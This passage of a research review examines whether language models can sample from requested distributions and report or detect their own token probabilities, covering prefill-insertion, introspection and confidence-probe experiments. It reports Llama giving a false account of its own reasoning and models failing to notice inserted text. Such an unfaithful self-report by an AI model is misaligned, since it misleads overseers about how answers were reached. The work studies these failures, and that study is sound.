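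The same weakness appeared when Zhao and colleagues asked models to write medical multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6 per cent of the correct answers at C and 4.5 per cent at A. GPT-4o put 46.8 per cent at B and 5.5 per cent at D.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found equally poor results for Gemini and Qwen3 models on three tasks: picking a digit from 0 to 9, a number between 0 and 1, and a number from a bell curve. If the models had sampled correctly, the chance of seeing such large deviations would have been below 10⁻⁴¹ in all 12 combinations of model and task. Changing the temperature, top-p or top-k didn't fix the problem. At temperatures up to 10, the models still failed and often didn't put a number in the requested format.

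To show why this could matter in practice, they also told three Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, choosing each equally often so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. An attacker who targeted the least-inspected server would have succeeded 96.6 to 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if the models had chosen evenly.

Gu and colleagues then turned off reasoning, asked for a random digit, and read the probabilities for the first token directly. OLMo 3 7B Think, an open reasoning model, gave the digit 3 a probability of 69 per cent, while the base version of the same model gave every digit between 6 and 14 per cent. Qwen3-8B was similar, with 66 per cent on one digit after post-training and between 5 and 14 per cent on each digit before it. Post-training therefore seems to cause much of the problem. The base models' flatter distributions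 may reflect the variety of digits in their training text, so they aren't evidence that those models could produce heads 70 per cent of the time on request.

### Several answers in one context

A model that gives several answers in one reply can adjust later answers to compensate for earlier ones. When Yang and Zhang asked for two answers at a time, the first was as lopsided as before. When the requested share of 1s was 49 per cent, the first answer was 0 and the second was nearly always 1, so the pair was close to an even split. With ten answers per reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average share of 1s was fairly close to the requested share.

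These averages can hide a lack of randomness. If each answer has a 15 per cent chance of being 1, a set of ten should contain exactly one 1 about 35 per cent of the time and three or more about 18 per cent of the time. Most of the models produced exactly one 1 much more often than that. A model can reach the right total by counting its earlier answers and choosing each next one with near certainty, so the total doesn't show that it ever set a token probability to the requested value.

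Zhao and colleagues also asked for 1,000 samples in a single reply. GPT-4o did best, passing for six of the 15 distributions, while the median model passed for one. For the two models they tested at different lengths, accuracy fell beyond about 1,000 samples. Gu and colleagues found that some long replies repeated the same values every ten samples. When they instead made separate requests and listed all the previous samples in each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched an even distribution over digits reasonably well. But it tended to avoid the digit it had just chosen, which a fair sampler wouldn't do.

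### Recognizing a distribution and sampling from it

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, measured what they call the knowledge–sampling gap in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They used a Python program to generate a set of 100 zeros and ones at each of 11 probabilities from 0 to 1, then asked the model whether each set could have come from a source with a given probability. The model was good at rejecting wrong probabilities, and the few times it rejected the right one were mostly due to chance variation in the sets.

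They then had the model generate the zeros and ones itself, in separate requests, and asked it to judge these sets. It usually decided that the sets didn't match the requested probability, except when that probability was 0 or 1. The sets contained too many ones.

The model could therefore tell from its own samples that it had missed the target. This isn't evidence that it knew its own token probabilities, because any reader could have done the same by counting the ones in the text and comparing the total with a stated number.

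The wording of the prompt affected accuracy. Llama's average error over 101 requested probabilities was 25 percentage points when the prompt stated only the probability of a 1, and 12 when it stated both probabilities. The best wording differed between models. Longer reasoning slightly improved Llama's results but had no consistent effect on Qwen2.5 or GPT-4.1 nano, and sometimes increased their errors.

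Llama's reasoning suggests why. When asked to output 1 with probability 0.75, it proposed flipping a fair coin three times, wrote "Assuming the flips are: tails, heads, tails" and answered 1. No coin was flipped, so the results were only as random as the sampling of the tokens that described them. The reasoning was also a false account of how Llama reached its answer.

### Verbalized rejection sampling

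Xiao and colleagues reduced the error by adapting rejection sampling, a standard method for turning samples from one distribution into samples from another. To get 70 per cent heads from a fair coin, the method keeps every head, keeps each tail with probability 3/7 (about 0.43), and flips again after a rejection. Out of 100 flips, this keeps about 50 heads and 21 tails, so about 70 per cent of the kept results are heads.

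In the verbalized version, an ordinary program flips the fair coin. The prompt describes the target distribution, the fair coin and the result of the flip, and the model decides whether to accept the result. The model still has to make a random decision, which it does badly, but its errors matter less. For a target of 70 per cent heads, it should always accept heads, which needs no randomness, and accept tails with probability 0.43. If it instead accepts tails with probability 0.30, an error of 13 percentage points, the share of heads rises to 77 per cent, an error of 7 points.

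Xiao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the method beats direct sampling as long as the model's error stays below a limit that depends on the target. The limit is 43 percentage points for a target of 70 per cent but only about 1 point for a target of 99 per cent, because the method starts from a fair coin, which is far from that target.

To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the algorithm, they also tested versions in which the proposed result was always 1. The model then had to make a single accept-or-reject decision with the required probability, without any outside randomness. These are the average errors for Llama:

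| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Direct request | 19.6 |
| Rejection sampling with random proposals | 6.0 |
| The same, with instructions for calculating the acceptance probability | 7.3 |
| Proposal always 1 | 11.7 |
| Proposal always 1, with the same instructions | 18.3 |

With 100 samples for each probability, even a perfect sampler would have an average error of about 3 points. The new prompt helped somewhat without random proposals, but mostly because Llama usually calculated the acceptance probability wrongly. Most of the improvement disappeared when the prompt made it calculate correctly. Rejection sampling itself produced a larger and more stable gain, reducing the error for all four models tested, by more than half in most cases.

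The coin flips come from an external program, so the method doesn't show that a model can generate randomness unaided. The model also only has to get its own probabilities roughly right, and doesn't need to know them.

### Supplying a random number

If the prompt contains a random number, the model can calculate its answer from that number instead of choosing at random. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3 models a number between 0 and 1 and asked for a random colour from a list of seven. Given 0.639, a model can multiply by 7 to get 4.47, drop the fraction to get 4, and take the fifth colour, because the numbering starts at zero. With this method, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters matched an even distribution over ten digits, and those with at least 8 billion also matched a bell curve, which requires a harder calculation. Because the calculation has one right answer, the method still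 works at a low temperature, and a high temperature matters only if it causes mistakes.

Reasoning helps when a model is given a random number, because the model can write out the calculation, but it doesn't help when the model has to invent the number. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3 returned 42 every time Gu and colleagues asked for a number from 1 to 100, and it still failed their tests with reasoning turned on.

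Models can also follow the steps of a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting value called a seed into numbers that look random. Given the code and a seed, Qwen3-8B produced the right digit 97.5 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3 per cent, compared with 21.3 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B. Each request needed a different seed, and when the researchers asked the models to choose it, the models favoured certain seeds and the bias returned.

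Whether running code lets a model randomize correctly depends on the surrounding software. In Gu and colleagues' tests, Gemini models wrote programs that called a random number function, but the results repeated from one request to the next, possibly because the software started from the same seed each time. The results became more reliable when the prompt told the model to take the seed from the current time, although Gemini 2.5 didn't always do so. In Yang and Zhang's tests, the chat versions of GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the right frequencies when explicitly told to use code.

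### Training models to match a distribution

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can teach a model to set its token probabilities to requested values. Using a method they call Calibration Fine-Tuning, they trained 12 open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on requests for one random number from a named distribution, and compared two forms of training.

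Soft-target training moves the network's probabilities for each next token toward target probabilities. Suppose the valid answers are 10, 12 and 25, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and each digit is one token. The targets for the first token are then 0.5 for "1" and 0.5 for "2". After "1", the targets are 0.4 for "0" and 0.6 for "2".

Hard-target training shows the network only individual answers drawn from the distribution, so the network has to learn the proportions from many examples. This training took about ten times as many steps. The two methods gave statistically indistinguishable results when the researchers used the same number of steps for both.

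Baldelli and colleagues trained models on 24 kinds of distribution and tested them on 12 others, including a biased coin and a distribution with four separate peaks. Nearly every model improved on the new kinds, and the error typically fell by a factor of two to four. The improvement also held when the request was worded differently.

A flatter distribution alone wouldn't have produced this result. The researchers tried to match the trained models by changing the sampling temperature of the original ones, but no single temperature gave both valid answers and a good fit. Even when they chose the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, the original version beat both trained versions only for the smallest Qwen3 model.

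Training on numbers also changed answers to open requests such as "name a random city". For Qwen3-14B, training with soft targets raised the average number of first tokens needed to cover 90 per cent of the probability from 3.5 to 536, and the share of different answers in 100 attempts rose from 11 to 49 per cent. In the two Llama models, however, the share of different answers fell. When writing multiple-choice questions, most models got better at spreading the correct answers over A to D, but several broke the required format more often. Many models also got worse at school mathematics problems, possibly because the training used short answers without reasoning.

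Baldelli and colleagues tested the models at a temperature of 1 with no top-p truncation. A model that had learned to give "heads" a probability of exactly 0.7 would produce 84 per cent heads at a temperature of 0.5. The training teaches the model to set its probabilities but gives it no information about the sampler. The researchers didn't ask the trained models to describe their distributions, so the results don't show whether better control leads to better self-reports.

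### Whether models expect their answers to vary

A model that cannot produce a requested distribution may still be able to report that its answers vary. In the favourite-season example, "summer" is the most likely answer but not the only one, so a good reply to "Would you say the same next time?" would be "probably, but not always". *SelfReflect* (2025) sets a higher standard, under which a model summarizes in one reply all the answers it might give and how likely each one is.

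In one task from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), a model reads a prompt and estimates how often its replies would have a particular feature if it answered many times. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92 per cent chance that its code for a programming problem would use at least one of a list of built-in functions, reasoning that the usual solution calls "max". Only one of the five programs it wrote used any of them. Five samples can't establish the true rate, but if it were 92 per cent, the chance of seeing one or none would be about 1 in 5,000. The model had mentioned the alternative it used most often, but treated it as rare. It seems to have estimated what programmers usually write instead of what it would write itself.

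Models also misjudged what would change their answers. Zeng and colleagues added a short misleading statement to a school mathematics problem and asked GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro whether it would change their answer. Both said no, but the statement changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini's in all ten.

The researchers chose these examples to illustrate errors. To score the 18 models fairly, they compared each one with a simple rule based only on that model's overall behaviour, such as always predicting "no change" for a model whose answers rarely change. Overall, the models did better than these rules but were far from perfect. On questions about whether an edit would change an answer, some small and mid-sized models beat the rule by more than several frontier models did.

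Models' answers also depend on how the question is worded. Blandfort and Pawar asked how many times out of 100 a model would abandon a correct answer after the user suggested a different one. When asked about "you", models often stated a policy, such as "I would not", and answered exactly 0, but the same models estimated a frequency when asked about a typical AI assistant.

A model that says it would give the same answer next time may therefore be stating an intention, not predicting what it will do.

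## How models react to improbable or inserted tokens

Researchers can also study how a model reacts to an improbable word by inserting one into its text. Suppose someone inserts "winter" into a model's reply where the model gave that word a probability of 0.09. The model might carry on as usual, turn back towards "summer", or become less certain about its next words. If asked, it might also report that it didn't choose the word. Any reaction other than carrying on could mean that the model detected a mismatch, but it wouldn't show that the model can report how improbable the word was.

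### Whether one unlikely word derails the text

In pretraining, a language model predicts each next word in text that people wrote. When it generates text, it predicts from its own earlier output instead, and one unlikely word can produce text unlike most of its training data. Researchers called this mismatch exposure bias, and many expected errors to accumulate as each odd word made the next one worse.

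In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), He, Zhang and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue four kinds of opening: real text, its own text, real text with the words shuffled, and random words. They saw no noticeable difference in quality between its continuations of real text and of its own text. Shuffled openings still led to fairly good text, and even random words led to text with some basic structure. They called this ability self-recovery.

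They also divided the quality score of continuations after real text by the score after the model's own text, so a ratio of 1 would mean the model's own errors did no harm. Using BLEU, a score based on short word sequences shared with reference texts, the ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for openings of 20 to 60 words. For shuffled openings it rose from 1.059 to 1.102, so badly damaged text did lower the score. The score covered only short continuations and did not measure whether they fitted the opening.

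Base models do drift over longer stretches. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters continue Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' entropy rose as they generated more text, whereas their average surprisal when reading human text stayed constant or fell slightly from position to position. On Wikipedia passages and stories, larger models drifted about as fast as smaller ones.

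Cao and colleagues propose an explanation close to the old worry. They suggest that a long text will eventually include a token the model rarely saw in training, and that this token derails what follows. They built this assumption into a simplified mathematical model, which predicted roughly how the drift would change with scale, but they didn't test it directly by inserting rare tokens. Their result is compatible with self-recovery, since a language model can write passable text after a bad opening while its uncertainty slowly rises over a thousand tokens.

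### Turning back and resampling

Models that reason in writing can also correct themselves openly. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model preferred indie or blockbuster games. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it answered consistently across seven rewordings. They then inserted a prefill, which is text placed in the model's own turn. It argued for the other option and broke off mid-sentence, and the model continued from there.

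Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position in 48.6 per cent of these cases. In one, it continued praising blockbusters for a while, then wrote "Actually though, wait" and settled on indie games. Wang and colleagues couldn't insert text into the hidden reasoning of closed models like this one, so they put it in the visible reply, marked as thinking. The result is only indirect evidence about how models recover from insertions in their hidden reasoning.

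In all eight models tested, the odds of abandoning an inserted position were 6.5 to 32.4 times as high when it contradicted the model's usual answer as when it agreed. A model that works out its preference again while writing would behave this way even without any sense of how improbable the inserted words were.

Some methods use a program outside the model to correct its output. Ordinary sampling keeps every token it draws, but *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (Gat, Shaul and colleagues, 2025) describes a sampling program that revisits recent tokens and may replace them. In the simplest version, it draws two tokens, redraws the first given the second, and then redraws the second given the new first. The program decides when to go back, but the model needs extra training to predict a token from the words on both sides. An 8-billion-parameter model with this training did about 10 per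 cent better, in relative terms, on reasoning and coding tests.

A self-report should describe the probability the network gave a word based on the earlier words alone, but the probability this model learns also depends on the word that comes next. Suppose the network gave "winter" a probability of 0.09, and the next word is one that follows "winter" half the time and "summer" or "autumn" 1 per cent of the time. Given that next word, the probability of "winter" is 0.83. If the program then replaces "winter", the final text contains no sign that the word was there.

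### Entropy on a model's own text

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for a reaction in the next-token distribution, without asking the model anything. For the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B, the median entropy of this distribution was 0.02 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) on the model's own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. For at least half of the positions in its own replies, the next token was almost certain.

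Chat replies differ from web pages in subject, style and layout, so this comparison can't show that authorship matters. For a fairer comparison, Asvin G. and Lindsey had Llama read answers that it and four other assistants had given to the same 20 questions. They presented each answer in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and without chat formatting. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was widest in the assistant's turn. Llama's base version showed no such gap.

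To test whether Llama's answers were simply more predictable than the others, the researchers had five models read one another's answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. This entropy gap was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion.

OLMo 3 32B came to have lower entropy on its own text during post-training. The base model didn't show this effect. After training on example responses, the model showed it only in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between pairs of responses extended it to the other formats, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widened it further. The first two stages use text that the model didn't generate during training, so a model doesn't need to be trained on its own output to react to it differently.

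Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the low entropy as implicit recognition, which is a stronger claim than is needed to explain the measurements. A network's predictions could be more certain after familiar phrasing even if the network represents nothing about who wrote it. Asvin G. and Lindsey list writing style, the assistant's character and stored intentions as possible cues, and leave open how much each contributes.

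### How surprisal changes the next prediction

Part of the effect may come from a running check on how well each token fits the prediction before it. The network could make this comparison because later positions can read the nearly finished predictions stored at earlier ones. Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for the result of this check in Llama's states after layer 21 of 80. They grouped positions by the surprisal of the latest token and averaged the states within each group. The averages lay along a curve, ordered from expected to unexpected tokens.

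They did the same for the entropy of the next prediction and found a similar curve. They then pushed the network's states towards different points on each curve, a technique called steering, and measured the entropy of the output. Steering across the whole range of the entropy curve, nearly one nat, changed the output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat contexts and 0.06 on web text. Steering along the surprisal curve had a much larger effect. Pushing states towards the points for unexpected tokens raised the output entropy, and pushing them towards the points for expected tokens lowered it. The network therefore uses its representation of surprisal to make its next prediction.

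The researchers also measured the effect of real tokens. They took a fixed text, recorded the entropy *H* of the next-token distribution and appended one token from that distribution. They then recorded the entropy *H*′ of the following prediction, and repeated this with tokens from 20 different ranks. If *S* is the surprisal of the appended token, the results roughly followed a straight line:

(*H*′ − *H*) / *H* ≈ *a* × (*S* − *H*) / *H* + β

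The left side is the relative change in entropy. The fraction on the right is the relative excess surprisal, which is zero when a token's surprisal equals its average under the network's predicted distribution. The slope *a* was similar for chat prompts, web text given to the post-trained model and web text given to the base model. The constant β was strongly negative for chat prompts and close to zero for the other two.

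In the season example, the entropy is 1.20 bits. The table uses invented values for the line, with a slope of 0.2 and β set to 0 for web text and −0.3 for chat.

| Word added | Surprisal (bits) | Relative excess surprisal | Next entropy, web text | Next entropy, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "summer" | 0.59 | −0.51 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| "autumn" | 2.03 | 0.69 | 1.37 | 1.01 |
| "winter" | 3.47 | 1.89 | 1.66 | 1.30 |

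On web text, "winter" makes the next prediction less certain and "summer" makes it more certain. In chat, the same differences appear alongside a general fall. At *T* = 1, the average surprisal of a sampled token equals the entropy, so the excess surprisal averages zero and β is the average change per token.

This rule also predicts that temperature affects entropy. At *T* = 0.5, the average surprisal in the example falls to 0.80 bits. With the invented slope and β at zero, entropy would fall by about 7 per cent after an average token. At *T* = 2, the average surprisal is 1.57 bits, and entropy would rise by about 6 per cent. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that when the base version of Llama continued web text, its entropy also decreased during generation at low temperature, increased at high temperature and stayed about level at *T* = 1.

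Llama's entropy stayed level at *T* = 1, whereas Cao and colleagues measured a steady rise at the same temperature. The Llama result comes from 20 continuations for each temperature, while Cao and colleagues averaged 5,000 for each model and kind of text. Entropy varies greatly from one position to the next, so a slow rise could easily be missed in 20 continuations.

This matters for self-reports because the network represents a quantity very close to the one a user might ask about. A network that represents 3.47 bits of surprisal for "winter" in effect represents its probability, 0.09. Its precision is less clear, because the curve averages over many positions and can hide large errors on single tokens. Steering also doesn't show that the model can express the signal in words, since the researchers measured only its effect on the next prediction.

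### Asking whether the opening was inserted

Asvin G. and Lindsey also asked Llama for a judgement in words, using open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". The post-trained model kept choosing the same few topics, covering far fewer in 50 samples than the base model did. They then inserted an opening such as "Haggis is", taken from the model's own answer to a direct request to describe haggis. Over the next few hundred tokens, entropy was higher after the open request than after the direct one, although the opening was the same.

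The prompt gave a 50 per cent chance that researchers had written the beginning of the model's reply. The model had to answer the question, analyse its answer for signs of insertion, and end with a verdict. In the five subject areas where short insertions reliably triggered detection, it gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99.

To find out what the verdict depended on, the researchers replaced the keys and values cached at the user's words with those from the paired request. For example, when the model had received the open request and an inserted opening about haggis, they swapped in the entries for the direct request about haggis. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four subject areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. In the reverse swap, when the model had chosen its own food, entries from the haggis request made it report an insertion that hadn't happened. This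 worked at some point in the reply for all eight subject areas.

The swap flipped the verdict even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, just as it began its analysis. By then, the model had already processed every word of the answer, so the swap could not change anything it had registered about their surprisal. The model must therefore have compared the answer with the stored states of the request when prompted for a judgement, instead of looking up a mismatch it had noted earlier.

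In a further test, the researchers calculated how the swap changed the output of attention at each layer, then split that change into a part within the directions that represent surprisal and entropy and a part outside them. Adding only the part within those directions did not change the verdict, while adding only the part outside them reproduced the full effect. The higher entropy after an odd opening and the model's stated verdict about it therefore come from different mechanisms.

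Asvin G. and Lindsey describe the stored states as the model's intent, but the cache entries at the user's words also carry the meaning of those words, so the swap doesn't separate intention from request. After the swap, the network may have been processing a request to describe haggis, which would make an answer about pizza look out of place. Swapping only the upper-layer states would distinguish the effect of a stored plan from the effect of rereading a changed request.

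The model's written analysis doesn't establish how it reaches its verdict. In one example with an inserted opening about the colour blue, Llama wrote that the first sentence was more poetic than its usual tone. But the prompt had suggested looking for changes of style, and the cache experiments show that the verdict can change while the style of the answer stays the same.

### A word the model did not choose

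In an earlier, related experiment, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey gave Anthropic's Claude models a sentence and asked which word came to mind. He filled in the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread" after a sentence about a crooked painting, and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically said it was an accident.

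Lindsey then reran the conversation and added a vector representing "bread" to the network's activations while it processed the sentence, so that the concept was present before the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1 now often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding the vector later, while the network read the question about the accident, had no similar effect. The answer therefore depended on what the network had represented before the word appeared, not just on whether "bread" was active when it answered.

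Lindsey tested 50 random sentence-word pairs and compared the result with runs that had no added vector or one for an unrelated concept. The drop in apologies was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller in many of the other models. It was strongest when he added the vector slightly over halfway through the network. Adding it about two-thirds of the way through was ineffective, though that position worked best in his other tests, in which models reported an added concept or named it while copying out a sentence. He takes this as a sign that models use separate mechanisms for different kinds of report.

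This design comes closer than the cache swap to showing whether a model consults a stored prediction or rereads the question, because the vector left the lower layers and the sentence's words unchanged. Lindsey also checked that models could still copy out the sentence. But adding "bread" halfway up the network may make the sentence seem partly about bread, and a model that worked out its likely reply afresh from those altered states would also find the word reasonable. Lindsey describes rereading the text and consulting a stored intention as two ends of a spectrum, and his result puts Claude somewhere away from the rereading end.

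He suggests that the network uses attention heads to check whether the word in the reply agrees with the reply its earlier states had prepared. This check would produce a measure of likelihood, which could in principle vary by degrees. But the question allowed only "meant it" or "accident" as answers, and nearly all the random words were extremely unlikely, so the experiment couldn't show whether the measure varies by degrees.

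Some evidence suggests that such mechanisms detect a mismatch but provide little detail about it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's separate test of whether models notice an added concept, using large open models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify it, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words.

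### What gives an insertion away

A model can detect inserted text without estimating its probability, because the text may carry other clues. Wang and colleagues also asked models in a follow-up message whether any of their earlier words had been inserted. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9 to 35 per cent of inserted passages that opposed its preferences, depending on their position, and none of the untouched passages.

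With inserted reasoning, Claude turned back without flagging anything in 25 per cent of cases, and flagged the passage but went along with it in 11 per cent. When the researchers had another model rephrase the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often but turned back about as often as before. Flagging therefore seems to depend on the passage's style, and turning back on whether the passage conflicts with the model's preference.

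Some clues to authorship were unrelated to wording. In one set of coding transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in the messages. Claude cited the tags as evidence of authorship, and removing them substantially changed its answers. Some models were also more likely to claim a coding attempt as their own if it had succeeded.

Detection also depends on how models are asked. Models detected more when they were given a warning or room to reason, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 95 per cent of inserted reasoning under the strongest prompt, but warnings also increased false alarms. Models hardly ever commented without being asked. In a test that asked 14 models only to continue a conversation containing a replaced message, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever pointed out the replacement.

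### From authorship to probability

Whether a word was inserted and how probable it was are different questions, but the answers are related. Suppose, as in the test on Llama, that an insertion happens half the time, and that the person inserting a season picks one of the three at random. An ideal judge would calculate

P(inserted | word) = (1/3) / (1/3 + the network's probability for the word)

This gives 33 per cent for "summer", 58 per cent for "autumn" and 79 per cent for "winter". If a model's verdicts varied in this way, anyone who knew how the insertions were chosen could work out its token probabilities from them, even if the model never stated one.

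The calculation also shows why a yes-or-no verdict can mislead. The sampler draws "winter" 9 per cent of the time without any insertion, yet an ideal judge would still suspect one. If a user asked "Did you mean to say that?", such a judge would call the word an accident, even though the network had produced it in the ordinary way.

Experiments that insert very unlikely words reveal little about whether a model can tell how unlikely a word was. If the inserted word is picked at random from a list of 50, and insertions happen half the time, the ideal estimate of the chance that a word was inserted is 95 per cent when the model gave it a probability of 0.001 and 99.5 per cent when it gave 0.0001. A tenfold difference in the model's probability therefore barely changes the estimate. An off-topic food or a random word after an unrelated sentence probably falls in this range, so a model could succeed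 in these experiments by detecting only that a word is very unexpected.

Appending tokens from 20 ranks would give a better test. A researcher could insert words with known probabilities ranging from, say, 0.01 to 0.9, and ask the model for a verdict and a probability estimate for each. The researcher could then steer the surprisal representation while the model answers, to test whether the estimate depends on the same signal that changes the next prediction.

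## Internal signals behind stated confidence

A weak correlation between stated confidence and token probability doesn't show how the network arrived at the stated number. Researchers investigate this with three main tools. A probe is a simple predictor, usually linear, trained to estimate some quantity from the network's activations. Ablation removes one part's contribution, often by replacing its output with an average, to test whether a behaviour depends on it. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to find out which of them transfer the behaviour. A probe shows only that information can be read from the activations, so researchers need ablation or patching to find out whether the network uses it.

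### When the network forms its judgement

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether the network works out its confidence only when the prompt asks for it, or evaluates the answer as soon as the answer is complete and looks up the result later. Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers, on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, Gemma's earlier answer, a line break, an instruction to rate the answer with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and a final colon where the rating should go. Because the network's computation at each position can't use later text, nothing it computes at the line break can depend on the request for a rating.

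The researchers averaged the activations for 25 answers that Gemma had given very high confidence ratings, did the same for 25 with very low ratings, and used the difference between the averages as a confidence vector. Adding this vector at the line break raised the rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon. At the token just after the line break, neither change affected the rating, although a probe could read confidence there too.

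For the patching test, the researchers replaced the vectors of the answer's words with averages from other questions, removing the information about what the answer was. The confidence rating fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original state at a single position and layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3 per cent of the lost confidence, while restoring the token after it recovered none. Restoring the final colon in the late layers recovered nearly all of it, which was inevitable because the network computes the rating from that state.

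The ablation test replaced the state at the line break with its average over 50 high-rated and 50 low-rated answers. This partly disrupted the ratings, again most strongly at layer 25. The researchers also moved the line-break state from a low-rated answer into the run for a high-rated one, which lowered the rating. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had much less effect, so the state carries information about confidence and not just the content of a particular answer.

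To trace the route, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9:

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon to the question and answer | About 10% |
| Final colon to the token after the line break (control) | About 10% |
| Final colon to the line break | About 21% |
| Line break to the answer | About 20% |

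Blocking attention from the line break to the answer had the largest effect in layers 22 to 28, and blocking attention from the colon to the line break had the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. This order fits the limits of the architecture. The confidence judgement is ready early enough for a later position to read it, with about 25 layers left, whereas the final token probabilities are not.

Information about confidence can also bypass the line break. The original prompt put more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the colon, and blocking the direct connection between them changed nothing, probably because the information could travel through the tokens in between. Cutting every later token off from the last word of the answer changed 50 per cent of ratings. When only the line break stayed connected to that word, 20 per cent changed. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with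 24 billion parameters, patching and swapping at the line break still worked, but ablating it had no effect. Information about confidence was also spread over the reasoning, especially near its end.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models evaluate an answer automatically as they write it. Their experiments support a slightly narrower claim, because Gemma was reading its answer in a new prompt, so its states weren't the same as when it first wrote the answer. Its ratings in the two settings correlated at 0.63. The network evaluates an answer before anyone asks it to, but perhaps it would do the same for an answer someone else had written.

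### How the judgement differs from the token probabilities

If stated confidence were a readout of token probabilities, those probabilities should predict it well. Kumaran and colleagues summarised the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens by their mean, minimum, maximum, variance, and first and last values. Together, these six measures explained 10 per cent of the variance in Gemma's confidence ratings, and the minimum alone explained about as much. Adding the activations at the line break raised the figure to 48 per cent at layer 40, the best layer.

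They also tried steering, patching and ablation at the colon just before the answer, where the network computes its probabilities for the answer's first token, and none of these changed the rating. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing whether a model uses its stored prediction when it states a confidence, and the result was negative. The rating came from a stored judgement about the answer that was not a copy of the token probabilities. In this test, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens separated right from wrong answers slightly better than the stated ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71.

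The 38 per cent figure needs careful interpretation. All six summaries describe the wording that Gemma used, and none captures the total probability of all wordings with the same meaning, or whether the remaining probability was on one rival answer or spread over many. A judgement based on either of these would count as unexplained here, even though it would report on the output distribution. The comparison also omits plain features of the text, such as how obscure the question looks. The best layer for prediction, 40, comes after the layers in which information moves from the line break to the colon, so part of what the probe found at layer 40 may never have reached the rating.

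Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma only about correctness, not how likely it had been to give its answer. Gemma might not use the same signal to answer both questions. Similarly, Llama keeps a running measure of surprisal, but that measure played no part in its judgments about inserted text.

### Present in the activations, missing from the report

A model's activations can contain information that its answers don't reflect. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine short numbered sentences, added a vector to its activations during one of them, and asked it which sentence had been altered. They also trained a probe to identify that sentence from the activations at the position where the model was about to answer. Early in pretraining, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model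 was right 11.1 per cent of the time, which is chance. By the end of base training, the probe was right 99.1 per cent of the time and the model 89.6 per cent.

The model's score depended heavily on the conditions. When the researchers added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the fully trained base model was right only 37.7 per cent of the time. The probe scored 37.2 per cent even on an untrained network with random weights, compared with 11.3 per cent when the researchers shuffled its labels. A probe can therefore find information that the network has never learned to use. The vectors were artificial and four times as long as a typical activation, and the probe had labelled examples while the model had none. But the same caution applies to any claim that a model "knows" something because a probe can read it.

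In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used probes to study confidence in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One probe predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, using activations from a prompt that asked only for the answer. In a Qwen base model, this probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rate. Another probe predicted the confidence the model would state when told to rate its chances without solving the problem.

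Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Two directions have a cosine similarity of 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine similarity between the two probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the network represents its chances of being right separately from the confidence it will state, and that overconfidence occurs because the network fails to read out a signal it already has.

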